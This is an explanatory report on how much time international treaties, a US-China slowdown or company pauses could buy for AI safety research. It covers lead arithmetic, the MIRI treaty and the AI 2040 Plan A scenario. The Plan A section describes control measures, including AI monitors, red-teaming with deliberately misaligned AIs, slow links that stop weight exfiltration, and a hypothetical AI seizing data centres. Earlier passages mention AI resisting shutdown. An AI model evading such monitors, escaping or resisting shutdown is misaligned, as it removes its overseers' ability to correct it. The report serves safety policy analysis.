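# How much time a pause or slowdown of AI would give safety research, from international treaty to no restraint

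## What lead time means and how it is counted

In AI safety, lead time is the calendar time people can spend making AI safe before anyone builds a system with dangerous capability, meaning one that could cause an existential catastrophe. Such a catastrophe would kill humanity or permanently end its control over its future. Many safety researchers think a sufficiently capable AI system could cause one, for example by pursuing goals nobody gave it and resisting attempts to stop it. Nobody knows what level of capability this would take, so forecasters estimate dates for milestones they can define more precisely. A lead time figure therefore means little unless readers know which milestone it refers to.

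Most of the work that needs this time is alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers intend, even when nobody is watching it. Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, makes the basic argument in his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He argues that safety work takes time, and that if developers at any stage don't have enough time to make sure the next generation of systems won't destroy humanity, then humanity is lost.

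AI companies increasingly use AI systems in the research that produces better ones. If a system could do all of that research, each generation would build the next, perhaps faster each time, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The same systems could also do alignment research, and Carlsmith relies on this because human alignment researchers are few and slow. He adds that the amount of time AI systems have for alignment work still matters, even if they do most or all of it.

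Handoff is the point at which people let AI systems take over development and safety work on their successors. Human researchers can correct little after that, so they need to find out beforehand whether they can trust the systems.

### Time to danger and distance to the next developer

Lead time involves two quantities that people often confuse. The first, T, is the time the fastest developer would need to reach dangerous capability at full speed. The second, the lead L, is the number of months the next developer or country needs to reach the leader's present capability.

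The time a company has before it reaches dangerous capability can differ widely from its lead over its nearest rival. A company may be two years from dangerous capability with a rival three weeks behind. Its safety researchers have two years to work, but at the end of them the company could pause for only about three weeks before losing first place. Another company may be three months from dangerous capability with its nearest rival two years behind. Its researchers have three months by default, but could have about two more years if the company chose to stop.

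Forecasts of T shortened sharply in November 2026. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, predicts a "Superhuman AI Researcher" at some point in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher and director of the OpenAI Foundation, gives a forecast for a threshold closer to dangerous capability itself. He sees about a one in three chance that a superintelligence able to overthrow governments will arrive within a year, according to HeadTopics' *「1年以内に超知能誕生の確率は3分の1」 OpenAI財団理事が開発の一時停止を提言*, a Japanese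 report of an interview with him. The newsletter writer Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent, and would be surprised but not shocked to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI does far worse on real work than forecasts of imminent superintelligence imply, but gives no alternative date.

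The fast forecasts rely heavily on one document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the central finding that since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. From this, Lifland and colleagues derive a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI alone. Even under their most aggressive model, the chance of that speed-up by November had been less than 4 percent.

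Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a statement in which Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the redactions on the grounds that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show others how to go faster.

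Naam objects that benchmarks favour clean problems over the messier ones of ordinary research, because a machine has to be able to grade the tasks. In OpenAI's data on its internal work, the length of task that AI completes with 80 percent success grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's benchmark chart predict. But Naam uses little or no Anthropic data, because Anthropic has not published equally detailed figures. The two sides are therefore looking at different companies and different measures, and both could be right about what they have seen.

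Past forecasts are a reason not to discount the fast view too heavily. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against eighteen months of progress and found that superforecasters, people with strong records in predicting world events, had underestimated it the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. But eighteen months is a short record, and it provides little evidence about whether AI can take over the parts of research that people still do.

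When planning safety work, how much the forecasts change matters almost as much as the dates they give. In August the AI Futures Project reported only slightly shorter timelines in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Three months later, Eli Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher had moved from about 2030 to 2027, so a research programme planned around the August date lost about three years of its schedule.

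None of these milestones is quite the same as dangerous capability. An AI that can replace a company's researchers might not be able to overthrow anyone, though it could help build something that can. Zvi distinguishes several other events, including the point when people effectively stop doing AI research and a "Point of No Return", after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. Lead time has run out by the Point of No Return at the latest, even if nothing visible has happened yet.

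### What a lead buys

A developer with a lead can slow down without immediately falling behind. Safety researchers call this "spending" or "burning" the lead. A pause holds general AI capability constant while other work continues. In a slowdown, also called pacing, capability keeps growing, but more slowly than it could.

The following arithmetic is an illustration and comes from none of the works cited. Count capability in months of progress at full pace. The rival stands at 0 today and the leader at L. The rival keeps moving at pace 1, and the leader slows to a pace v, somewhere between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed). After t months the rival stands at t and the leader at L + vt. They draw level when

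t = L + vt, which gives t = L/(1 − v).

At full speed, the leader would have reached L + t by then. It has actually reached t, so the frontier is L months behind where it would have been, regardless of the pace v.

If progress is counted in months of work at full pace, a leader with a six-month lead starts at 6 when its rival starts at 0. If the leader stops completely and the rival continues at full pace, the rival catches up after 6 months, and both are at 6 when the leader would have been at 12. If the leader instead slows to half pace, the rival catches up after 12 months, and both are at 12 when the leader would have been at 18. The half-pace slowdown lasts twice as long as the full stop, but both delay the frontier by six months.

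From then on, the rival sets the pace. If the leader continues slowly, it falls behind and delays nobody. Carlsmith calls this "dropping out of the race" to distinguish it from burning a lead. He sees possible reasons to do it, such as refusing to be the one who destroys humanity, or putting the freed resources into safety research that everyone can use. But it adds nothing to the six months unless others follow the example.

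If a leader at full speed is T months from dangerous capability and its rival is L months behind, the rival gets there after T + L months whatever the leader does. That sum is the most lead time the leader can secure alone. If T is 12 and L is 6, it is eighteen months. A leader that slows down may still not use its whole lead. If T is only 3 and L is still 6, a leader at half pace reaches dangerous capability after six months, which gains three months of delay and leaves the other three unused. To use its whole lead, it would have to go at a third of full pace or slower.

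The size of a lead determines how much delay is available, and the leader chooses only when to use it. Stopping early means studying today's weaker models. If the leader waits, researchers can study systems that are more like the dangerous ones and can do more of the safety research themselves, but waiting works only if the leader recognises the danger threshold before crossing it. Carlsmith is wary of relying entirely on one big pause. He would prefer standards that apply again at each new level of capability, with a real way of meeting them.

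The model also assumes that the rival moves at pace 1 regardless of the leader, but real followers depend heavily on leaders. This report uses "drafting" for what a follower gains by trailing closely: it can train its AI on the leader's outputs (distillation), read published ideas, copy methods that the leader has shown to work, or steal. When the leader stops, some of these gains end, so catch-up time, the time a follower actually needs to draw level, may exceed the lead measured beforehand. Theft, however, could erase a six-month lead in a day. Lifland and colleagues think that if American companies train a Superhuman AI Researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and maybe the model itself.

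A delay longer than L is possible only if the rival is also bound to slow down. If both developers keep to pace v, the gap between them never closes, and the delay grows by 1 − v months every month. Ten years at half pace would leave the frontier five years behind where it would otherwise have been, and a full stop for ten years would leave it ten years behind. The limit is then set by whoever is outside the agreement, either a country that never joined or a covert project (AI development hidden from the agreement's inspectors). Their distance behind the frontier replaces L.

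### Calendar months and months of progress

So far, each calendar month has brought a month of progress, but it will bring more once AI speeds up research. If research moves 1.9 times as fast as before, six calendar months will bring as much progress as 11.4 months did at the earlier rate.

Suppose a rival follows exactly the leader's path, six months later. When the leader's research speeds up, the calendar gap stays at six months, but the capability gap nearly doubles because the leader makes more progress in any half-year. If the leader then stops, the rival still catches up in six months, provided its own research speeds up just as the leader's did. A rival without comparable AI researchers, still moving at the old rate, would need 11.4 months. A rival that was six months behind at the old rate and then acquires the faster methods would catch up in a little over three months.

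This makes a statement such as "six months ahead" ambiguous. It may mean that the follower's best model matches what the leader had six months ago, but how long a pause can last depends on how fast the follower progresses from now on.

Outsiders also have trouble measuring a lead because the systems behind Anthropic's acceleration are unreleased internal models. The Indian Express lists three whose training runs finished between July and October 2026. A comparison of products on sale would miss them, and published measurements of the gap between the United States and China may miss unreleased models too.

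Individual productivity can rise much more than the pace of progress. In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic employees using the most capable internal model reported being, on average, about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI, while the company's measured pace of progress rose by a factor of 1.9. Lifland and colleagues accordingly treat a 1.7-fold acceleration of overall progress as much more significant than a 1.7-fold increase in staff productivity.

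### Six degrees of buy-in

The time safety research gets therefore depends largely on who agrees to slow down. Buy-in, the willingness of governments or companies to accept the disadvantages of slowing down, varied widely in the autumn of 2026. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow its work so that safety measures could catch up. Several rival companies supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed.

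Carlsmith thinks the common description of the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, may be too gloomy. Suppose the risk of extinction is 50 percent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if a rival does, and eventually 10 percent if neither rushes. You have good reason to race if the rival is certain to, but if it holds back, racing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, and winning may well not be worth that. Both racing and restraint can then be stable, and which one prevails depends partly on what each side expects of the other. The argument fails if one side does not believe in the danger, because that government would race regardless and would not want an agreement.

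The longest delays come from agreements between states. Carlsmith doubts that a ban could hold for several decades, given the number of possible developers, changes of government and the difficulty of policing research on algorithms. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, which the group offers as a recommendation, not a prediction, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group's own November forecast has since cast doubt on the 2030 date. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive well before then, delaying it until 2040 would take more than ten years of restraint, starting sooner.

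The table lists the cases from most buy-in to least. The last column gives the rough delay claimed for each, beyond the time it would take to reach dangerous capability at full speed.

| Degree of buy-in | Who slows down | Who remains free to race | Delay claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty that halts the approach to superintelligence | All major AI states and their companies | States outside the treaty; covert projects | Decades |
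| Verified US-China slowdown | Companies in both countries | Other countries; covert projects | About ten years |
| US slowdown without China | American companies | Chinese developers | Months, depending on how far behind China is |
| Voluntary slowdowns by companies | The companies that agree | Every other company, in any country | Weeks to months |
| One careful company in the lead | That company | The next company behind it | Months, at most its lead |
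| Safety team in a company that will not slow down | Nobody | Everyone, including the team's employer | None |

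## A treaty that halts the approach to superintelligence

The fullest plan for a delay of decades comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a complete treaty, with commentary on each article, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They believe catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). They define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, a definition close to that of dangerous capability. They want development to stop well before that point, while AI still cannot automate AI research.

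The United States and China would lead the treaty, but Scher and colleagues want every other country either to join or to be unable to build superintelligence. They estimate that if only those two countries stopped, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

### What governments would have to do

Developers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs. Governments would ban any run above 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in August 2025, took about three times as much, so the limit is below what companies had already done. Further training of existing models would have a stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP, because anyone can download many of them and nobody can recall them. For a new run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers would have to submit their code and data, use only approved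 methods and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Smaller runs would need no permission. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it.

People could keep using existing models. The treaty's technical body could exempt work in areas such as self-driving cars, medical technology and safety evaluations, even if that work exceeded the main limit.

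To enforce any of this, inspectors need to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip (about $500,000 worth in 2025), would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Large data centres could stay where they are, but owners of small clusters might have to move their chips. Inspectors would use cameras, power readings and repeat runs of declared work to check that the chips run old models and do not train new ones. They could also limit the connections between chips to speeds fast enough to run a model but too slow to train one. Owners would have to switch off any chips that inspectors could not check.

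New chips are easier to track because few companies make them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces about 90 percent of the most advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build.

The 120-day deadline looks optimistic. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 probably is too, but they are unsure about one with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. Their appendix allows two years to register the smallest clusters the treaty covers. They also estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

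Governments would also ban some research, because limits on chips would not stop people from finding better ways to use them. The ban would cover more efficient training methods for general-purpose AI, ways of spreading training across many small sites, and better AI chips. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations, and whistleblowers could claim asylum abroad. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, so keeping track of them seems possible. They admit that a handful of people pursuing a different approach on ordinary computers would be much harder to notice.

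Enforcement looks weaker than the rest of the treaty. A government that suspects another of cheating can request an inspection, and if the treaty's Executive Council approves, the suspected government must open the site within 24 hours. The council starts with two members, the United States and China, and decides by consensus. Either country could therefore block an inspection on its own territory or a formal finding that it had broken the treaty.

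That leaves each country with its own intelligence services and the right to act alone. Sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council would normally come first. As a last resort, a member with credible evidence could sabotage, seize or bomb the hardware, and the others would agree not to treat this as aggression. This is a dangerous way for two nuclear powers to settle a dispute about a data centre, and each might doubt that the other would act.

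The two governments also control the rules. The head of the technical body can change the compute limits immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after thirty days unless both governments approve it. Neither government alone can loosen the limits, or tighten them for long even if better algorithms have made the existing limits obsolete.

### How long the halt must last, and how long it can

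Scher and colleagues want governments to prepare for a halt lasting decades because nobody knows how hard alignment is. They think a five-year pause might substantially reduce the risk but still not be enough. If alignment turned out to be easy, governments could end the halt early, though they would probably still want years to deal with unemployment, misuse and concentration of power.

The proposal gives no figure for how long a halt can last. The treaty has no end date, and a country leaving it must give a year's notice and surrender its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. Earlier treaties show that such terms may do little to keep a country in. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to ban intermediate-range missiles indefinitely, and the United States withdrew in 2019.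 Even so, the ban lasted 32 years, about as long as the halt might need to last.

Scher and colleagues themselves name two threats to the treaty, countries outside it and covert projects inside it. MIRI replies that not every country has to join, because a coalition that controls advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access can deter and detect dangerous AI development in the rest. This works only as long as dangerous AI needs large numbers of specialised chips. A commenter on MIRI's reply points out that few people know how to build frontier AI, and that social pressure and governments would discourage them from joining covert projects.

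### How better algorithms wear down the limits

A model's capability depends on how much compute goes into its training and how much it learns from each operation. A better architecture, better data or a better training method lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. Scher and colleagues use an estimate from earlier research that the compute needed for a given capability has fallen about threefold every year.

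Suppose that the smallest dangerous system would take 10²⁷ FLOP to train on the day the treaty takes effect. The figure is an assumption for illustration, a thousand times the treaty's main limit. After t years of threefold progress, the same system takes 10²⁷/3ᵗ FLOP. This falls to the limit of 10²⁴ when

3ᵗ = 1,000, which gives t = ln 1,000 / ln 3 ≈ 6.3 years.

By then, 16 H100s, the largest cluster that nobody has to declare, could train the system in about two years. After 10.5 years, training it would take only 10²² FLOP, which the same chips could do in about a week, and the run would be small enough to need no permission.

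Governments could lower the limits as algorithms improve, but the clusters they have to find would shrink just as fast. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about five after one year and to a single chip after two and a half. Scher and colleagues' schedule for registering chips lists single chips as "Never".

The long halt therefore depends on the research ban. To keep the system in this example above 10²⁴ FLOP for thirty years, governments would have to slow algorithmic progress from a factor of 3 a year to about 1.26. A ban might achieve this, because past progress came from a large, well-funded industry that the treaty would mostly shut down. But nobody has tested such a ban, and progress that is slow on average can still include sudden jumps. The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, cut the compute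 needed by a factor of 7.2, which equals nearly two years of progress at a factor of 3 a year.

AI could also speed up forbidden research. Scher and colleagues accept that once AI can do much of the work of AI development, governments would have to police how people run models as well as how they train them, which is far more intrusive. In August 2025 they thought existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter. In the version published in July, Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) still call the treaty technically sufficient "if implemented today". METR's finding that AI caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic makes that harder to accept, because the treaty would leave existing models running and a covert project could use them to work on algorithms.

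Some people want to go further and make it a crime to spread advances in machine learning. In the discussion of AI 2040, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, one of them argues that researchers will probably publish an algorithm efficient enough to make superhuman AI on modest hardware. The scenario does nearly the opposite by making research public. One of its authors replies that restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but is open to them if there is political will. Another participant asks what secrecy would achieve if the American and Chinese governments both knew such an algorithm, since each could run it without the other noticing. The proponent answers that secrecy would only gain time.

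### Could limits on chips alone buy 15 to 30 years?

In the same discussion, a staff member of Lightcone, an organisation that worked on AI 2040 for many months, proposes relying mainly on restricting chips. Governments would heavily restrict the supply of compute and let algorithms keep improving, though much more slowly than today. The staff member thinks that in many possible worlds this would gain 15 to 30 years "on its own", but gives no calculation.

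The formula above can test the claim. The table shows how long the compute needed to train a dangerous system takes to fall to the amount someone could still gather under the restrictions. All the gaps and rates except the threefold rate are illustrative.

| Compute needed at the start, relative to what is available | Need falls 3-fold a year | Need falls 1.5-fold a year | Need falls 1.2-fold a year |
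|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2 years | 6 years | 13 years |
| 100 times | 4 years | 11 years | 25 years |
| 1,000 times | 6 years | 17 years | 38 years |

At the historical rate of algorithmic progress, even a thousandfold gap closes in six years. The estimate therefore assumes that a shortage of chips would slow algorithmic research dramatically, which could be true. Another participant in the discussion estimates that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale compute. If that is right, and the restrictions stopped all of that progress, the compute needed would fall only about 1.12-fold a year, and even a tenfold gap would last 21 years. But the 90 percent figure is only a commenter's estimate, and researchers would still have the chips that already exist.

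It also assumes that nobody finds a radically more efficient method. A comment under *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* argues that breakthroughs that work with far less compute than the frontier uses have been rare. But Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, thinks people will reach human-level AI by experimenting with small models, and that once they find the new method, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence. If he is right, restricting chips would gain little time.

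The size of the gap also matters, and the gap shrinks each year that governments wait. If the AI Futures Project's November forecasts are roughly right, it could already be closer to the table's first row than its last. A treaty could then provide fifteen years only if algorithmic progress almost stopped. That estimate is possible under favourable assumptions but much too uncertain to plan around.

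### A halt or a controlled slowdown

Supporters of a controlled slowdown also want the United States and China to stop racing, but they would let AI capabilities keep growing under supervision. AI 2040 is their most detailed plan. One author calls the shutdown option a serious proposal that "might even be better" than that plan.

The main worry in AI 2040, which Carlsmith shares, is that no agreement would last for decades. Agreements like these often broke down in the wargames run for AI 2040. If an agreement is likely to collapse anyway, AI 2040 favors using the time for as much safety research as possible. Supporters of a halt accept that the world could change for the worse in thirty years. But they see no reason for a halt to end in a sudden rush, because governments that can control the pace could still choose to go slowly afterwards.

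A collapse might also do more damage after a slowdown than after a halt. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* makes this objection to AI 2040, whose recommended slowdown is called Plan A. In that plan, algorithmic progress pauses around 2030 while the world's compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the deal then failed, developers would race with some 10,000 times as much compute as at the start.

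Supporters of a halt could go further and dismantle the chips and the factories that make them. Scher and colleagues think a country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild, but they chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI. An AI 2040 author warns that dismantling could give a covert project with 100,000 chips a decisive advantage, whereas the same project would matter little in a world full of data centres. By 2040 the project might have made its algorithms ten or a hundred times more efficient while countries were still negotiating how to restart.

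The two sides also disagree about what researchers need. Supporters of a slowdown think alignment research needs compute, money and capable AI systems as well as time. They would keep making AI more capable for as long as monitoring and restrictions can prevent serious harm, even if the AI is misaligned. They fear that a ban on AI research would also restrict alignment research. Under the treaty, for example, an experiment that retrains a large existing model would have to stay below 10²³ FLOP unless it got an exemption.

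Scher and colleagues doubt that AI can safely solve alignment for superintelligence. The first systems able to replace human researchers may not be good enough to do it, and more capable ones would be more dangerous. The systems would have to be either aligned or controllable, and Scher and colleagues think neither is likely. Other supporters of a halt add that negotiating a treaty would take at least a year and probably longer. They expect AI by then to be about as capable as it can safely be, and they think researchers could still get a lot more out of the existing models. Researchers who really needed more compute for a project could ask the international body for it. The two sides could therefore allow some of the same experiments, but under a halt researchers would have to argue for each exception.

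Critics also say that the treaty has no way to end. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for ending it: years of success in alignment research, a consensus that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a single development project under global monitoring. But these conditions appear only in the commentary, without a test that a government could pass or fail, and either the United States or China could block a restart. Supporters of a halt answer that people who know more should make this decision later, once developers can present credible evidence that a system is safe. Some would also use the time to make humans more intelligent before development resumes. An AI 2040 author replies that once the international body starts to approve new systems, the halt has become a controlled slowdown. That seems right, and it narrows the dispute to how much evidence governments should demand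 before development continues and how long they are prepared to wait for it.

It is also not clear that a halt is harder to achieve politically. Its supporters argue that a government willing to monitor every large data centre and hold back its own companies would already be doing most of what a halt requires. Scher and colleagues sketch a gradual route that begins with joint declarations, hotlines and shared information about data centres. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related draft from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, advises against smaller first steps that leave AI research running, because the danger may not become much clearer before it is too late. An AI 2040 author thinks a halt is probably a little harder to achieve, but isn't sure. Many voters distrust technology companies and might prefer a plan that stops AI to one that lets it automate much of the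 economy.

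## A verified US-China slowdown lasting about ten years

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, its plan for a controlled slowdown, in July 2026. The plan is a scenario, not a forecast, in which Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Daniel Kokotajlo and three colleagues describe, year by year, what they think governments should do to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the group thinks people can delay superintelligence but not prevent it.

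In the story, the American government makes only good decisions, while other governments pursue their own interests and cheat when it benefits them. The authors put the chance that governments adopt Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 percent. Kokotajlo, who leads the group, said in an interview that he sees about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if they do (*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). At those odds of adoption, a ten-year delay averages out to between six months and two years. But safety researchers can't plan around the average, because they will get either most of the decade or none of it.

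### From a stopgap to inspected data centres

In the scenario, AI is the deciding issue in the 2028 American presidential election, and the United States makes a deal with China in 2029. As a temporary first step, both countries declare their computing capacity, and everyone stops training new models while negotiators work out permanent rules. Companies may keep running the models they already have, so inspectors need a way to tell running a model from training one.

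Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains the permanent system in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, find the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres that both sides can inspect. Most AI chips are easy to find because they sit in data centres the size of small cities, which use as much electricity as a power plant produces. Sales records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC lead to many of the others. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that governments could trace 98.5 percent of all chips this way. Sales records are less useful for finding chips that smugglers have already brought into China.

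American auditors would work in Chinese data centres and Chinese auditors in American ones, using monitoring devices that show what the chips are doing. Alexander estimates that engineers would need one or two years to get these devices ready. Kokotajlo expects the first ones to cost less than ten billion dollars in total, and later ones to add 0.1 to 1 percent to the price of a new data centre. Governments could easily afford that. The delay is the bigger problem, because the two countries would have to rely on cruder stopgap methods until the devices were ready.

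Under a proposal called total research transparency, companies would also have to publish how they train their frontier models, including the architectures, training methods and alignment techniques. Customers' conversations would stay private. The models' weights, the numbers produced by training and needed to run a copy, would also stay private because a covert project could build on them. Outsiders could check every company's safety work and spot dangerous practices early. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the benefit in its subtitle as learning what is scary and no longer doing it.

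Requiring companies to publish their discoveries is also meant to slow the search for better algorithms, since a company earns less from a discovery it has to share. This is doubtful, because companies would still profit from being first, and the rule might even attract the many researchers who like to publish. Dean has conceded much of this point on a podcast, according to a comment under the AI Futures Project's announcement. He accepts that regulators would have to do most of the slowing.

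The two governments also agree that if the deal fails, all the compute built since it began must be destroyed. This is meant to prevent a race, because compute keeps growing under the deal. Kokotajlo thinks that developers racing after a collapse might have ten or even a hundred times as much compute as they would otherwise have had. Forethought's figure is much higher, at 10,000 times. To make the destruction happen, China builds its new data centres in Canada, and the United States builds its own in Mongolia. If the deal ends, American and Canadian forces move to seize the Chinese data centres, and China destroys its chips before the Americans can take them. The same happens in Mongolia with the roles reversed. The proposal calls this mutually assured compute destruction, and also suggests kill switches that the rival country controls.

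This is a lot to ask of the United States, China and the countries that would host their data centres. One critic quoted in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* can't imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres, especially if Canada was chosen because the United States can easily reach it.

The threat also becomes harder to carry out as the decade goes on. By 2036 only 8 percent of Americans in the scenario still have paid work, and everyone receives a dividend from the AI economy. Destroying the data centres would then wipe out most people's income. A government might do that to stop a rival from building superintelligence, but it would be unlikely to do so over a small or doubtful violation. Cheats could exploit this by breaking the rules a little at a time.

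### What a covert project could do with the missing chips

The scenario assumes that China will hide as many chips as it can and train dangerous AI with them. Alexander supposes that China hides 1.5 percent of its own chips. The scenario's supplement on covert projects, which a commenter quotes under *Additional research for Plan A*, estimates that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without leaving clear evidence (80 percent confidence interval). This estimate assumes that China started a year before the deal and that the United States enforced the rules competently. The median is equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, before allowing for the chance that someone later discovers the project.

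Part of the scenario follows such a covert project, which has only about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and about half of them are used for AI research, so the open developers have about 200 times as much research compute as the covert project. In the AI Futures Project's discussion, one author gives this as the main reason the project progresses so slowly.

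A commenter there calculates from the scenario's dates that the covert project would match top human experts around 2043 and reach superintelligence around 2044. If the open developers raced instead, they would reach it in about 2031, roughly a year after the permanent system takes effect. The covert project would therefore take about fourteen years to do what the open developers could do in one.

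Those dates allow a rough check, though it is much simpler than the paper's model. With 200 times less compute, the work takes about 14 times as long, which is close to the square root of 200. The table applies the same square-root rule to other amounts of hidden compute, starting in 2030.

| Hidden compute, in H100s | Share of world AI compute | Advantage of open research | Time to superintelligence | Arrival |
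|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.1% | 500 times | 22 years | 2052 |
| 500,000 | 0.25% | 200 times | 14 years | 2044 |
| 1.5 million | 0.75% | 67 times | 8 years | 2038 |
| 2.8 million | 1.4% | 36 times | 6 years | 2036 |

With the median amount, the covert project would finish in 2038, two years before the open developers. The date could be later because inspectors might find the project and because, as a commenter points out, AI chips may mostly break after about five years of use and a covert project would struggle to replace them. It could be earlier if the project learns a lot from published research. Alexander reports the group's estimate as "somewhere north of a decade", but by this rule that holds only if the hidden stock is well below the group's median. The group's members disagreed about covert projects while writing the scenario, and *Additional research for Plan A* says they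 are still very uncertain.

The open developers therefore have to finish alignment before the covert project finishes its superintelligence, which limits how slowly they can go. A slower pace is safe only if the covert project has fewer chips or learns less from everyone else.

This is why the proposal is for AI to improve mainly through more compute and as little as possible through better algorithms. A covert project can copy a published algorithm, but it needs its own data centres. The more progress depends on compute, the further the project falls behind.

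A critic in the same discussion disputes the claim that a covert project would matter less in a world full of data centres. If the project built a smarter AI than anyone else had, that AI could seize some of the world's many data centres and robots. If there were few to seize, it would have to build its own, which spies would probably notice.

The starting date matters too. In the scenario, the deal begins a year before companies have an automated coder, an AI that can do all of a company's programming. One author says that things look very good in that case and better if governments start earlier, but that covert projects become much more worrying if governments start later. The group's November forecast puts a Superhuman AI Researcher, which is more advanced than an automated coder, in 2027. If that is right, a covert project that began in 2029 could have AI researchers from the start.

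### How capability rises, and what developers must show

In the early 2030s, companies start to train more capable models again, up to a shared ceiling that the two governments raise together. Before a company goes further, it has to present a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that the new system can't cause a catastrophe. Each government regulates its own companies, but because the research is public, the other government can object and ask for a ban.

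At first, a company has to show that people could prevent serious harm even if its AI were misaligned, an approach researchers call control. It doesn't yet have to show that the AI is aligned. The company's AIs work in secure data centres, where guards search people for storage devices as they leave. AIs from other companies and countries watch everything the company's AIs do and report anything suspicious to people. Security teams try to break the defences with help from AIs that act as if they were misaligned. Researchers also create AIs that really are misaligned, under strict conditions, to measure how well they can hack and manipulate. The company has to show that AIs with those abilities couldn't escape.

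The links to the outside world would also be so slow that an AI would need decades to copy its own weights over them. If the weights filled 10 terabytes, to take an illustrative figure, a link that needed twenty years to carry them would move about 16 kilobytes, or roughly 2,600 words of text, per second. That is plenty for a research group, but a data centre that serves millions of customers would need far more. Companies would therefore have to rely mainly on the monitoring for AIs that do much of the world's work.

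In Plan A, AI reaches the level of top human experts in the mid-2030s, and the two governments hold it there. The plan is based on the view that control can work up to this level but would fail against superintelligence. One author says that if control failed sooner, governments would have to pause at a lower level. A sceptic in the discussion thinks control has been unreliable since companies introduced models that reason at length before they answer. If so, the pause would have to begin below the level of today's AI, and Plan A would lose the expert-level AIs it depends on for research.

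Next, developers have to make the expert-level AIs honest and cooperative enough to do serious alignment research, though they don't yet have to guarantee good behaviour in every situation. Companies would then put enormous numbers of these AIs to work. Kokotajlo finds it plausible that a billion aligned AI researchers, thinking a hundred times as fast as people, could solve alignment in a few years. Together they would do 100 billion years of thinking every year, although more thinking wouldn't speed up some experiments. He thinks even a decade probably wouldn't be enough if only people did the research.

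The AIs would use this time to develop successors that people can understand much better, perhaps even systems that can be proven safe. Around 2040 in the scenario, once developers are very confident that AIs are fully aligned, governments give the AIs final control over matters such as the use of nuclear weapons, though human leaders still decide policy. The safety requirements are stricter still for superintelligence, because a method that works for expert-level AI may not work for something far more capable. In the scenario, superintelligence follows soon after the handover, but Alexander says this is for the sake of the story, and that the AIs should have until 2100 if they need it.

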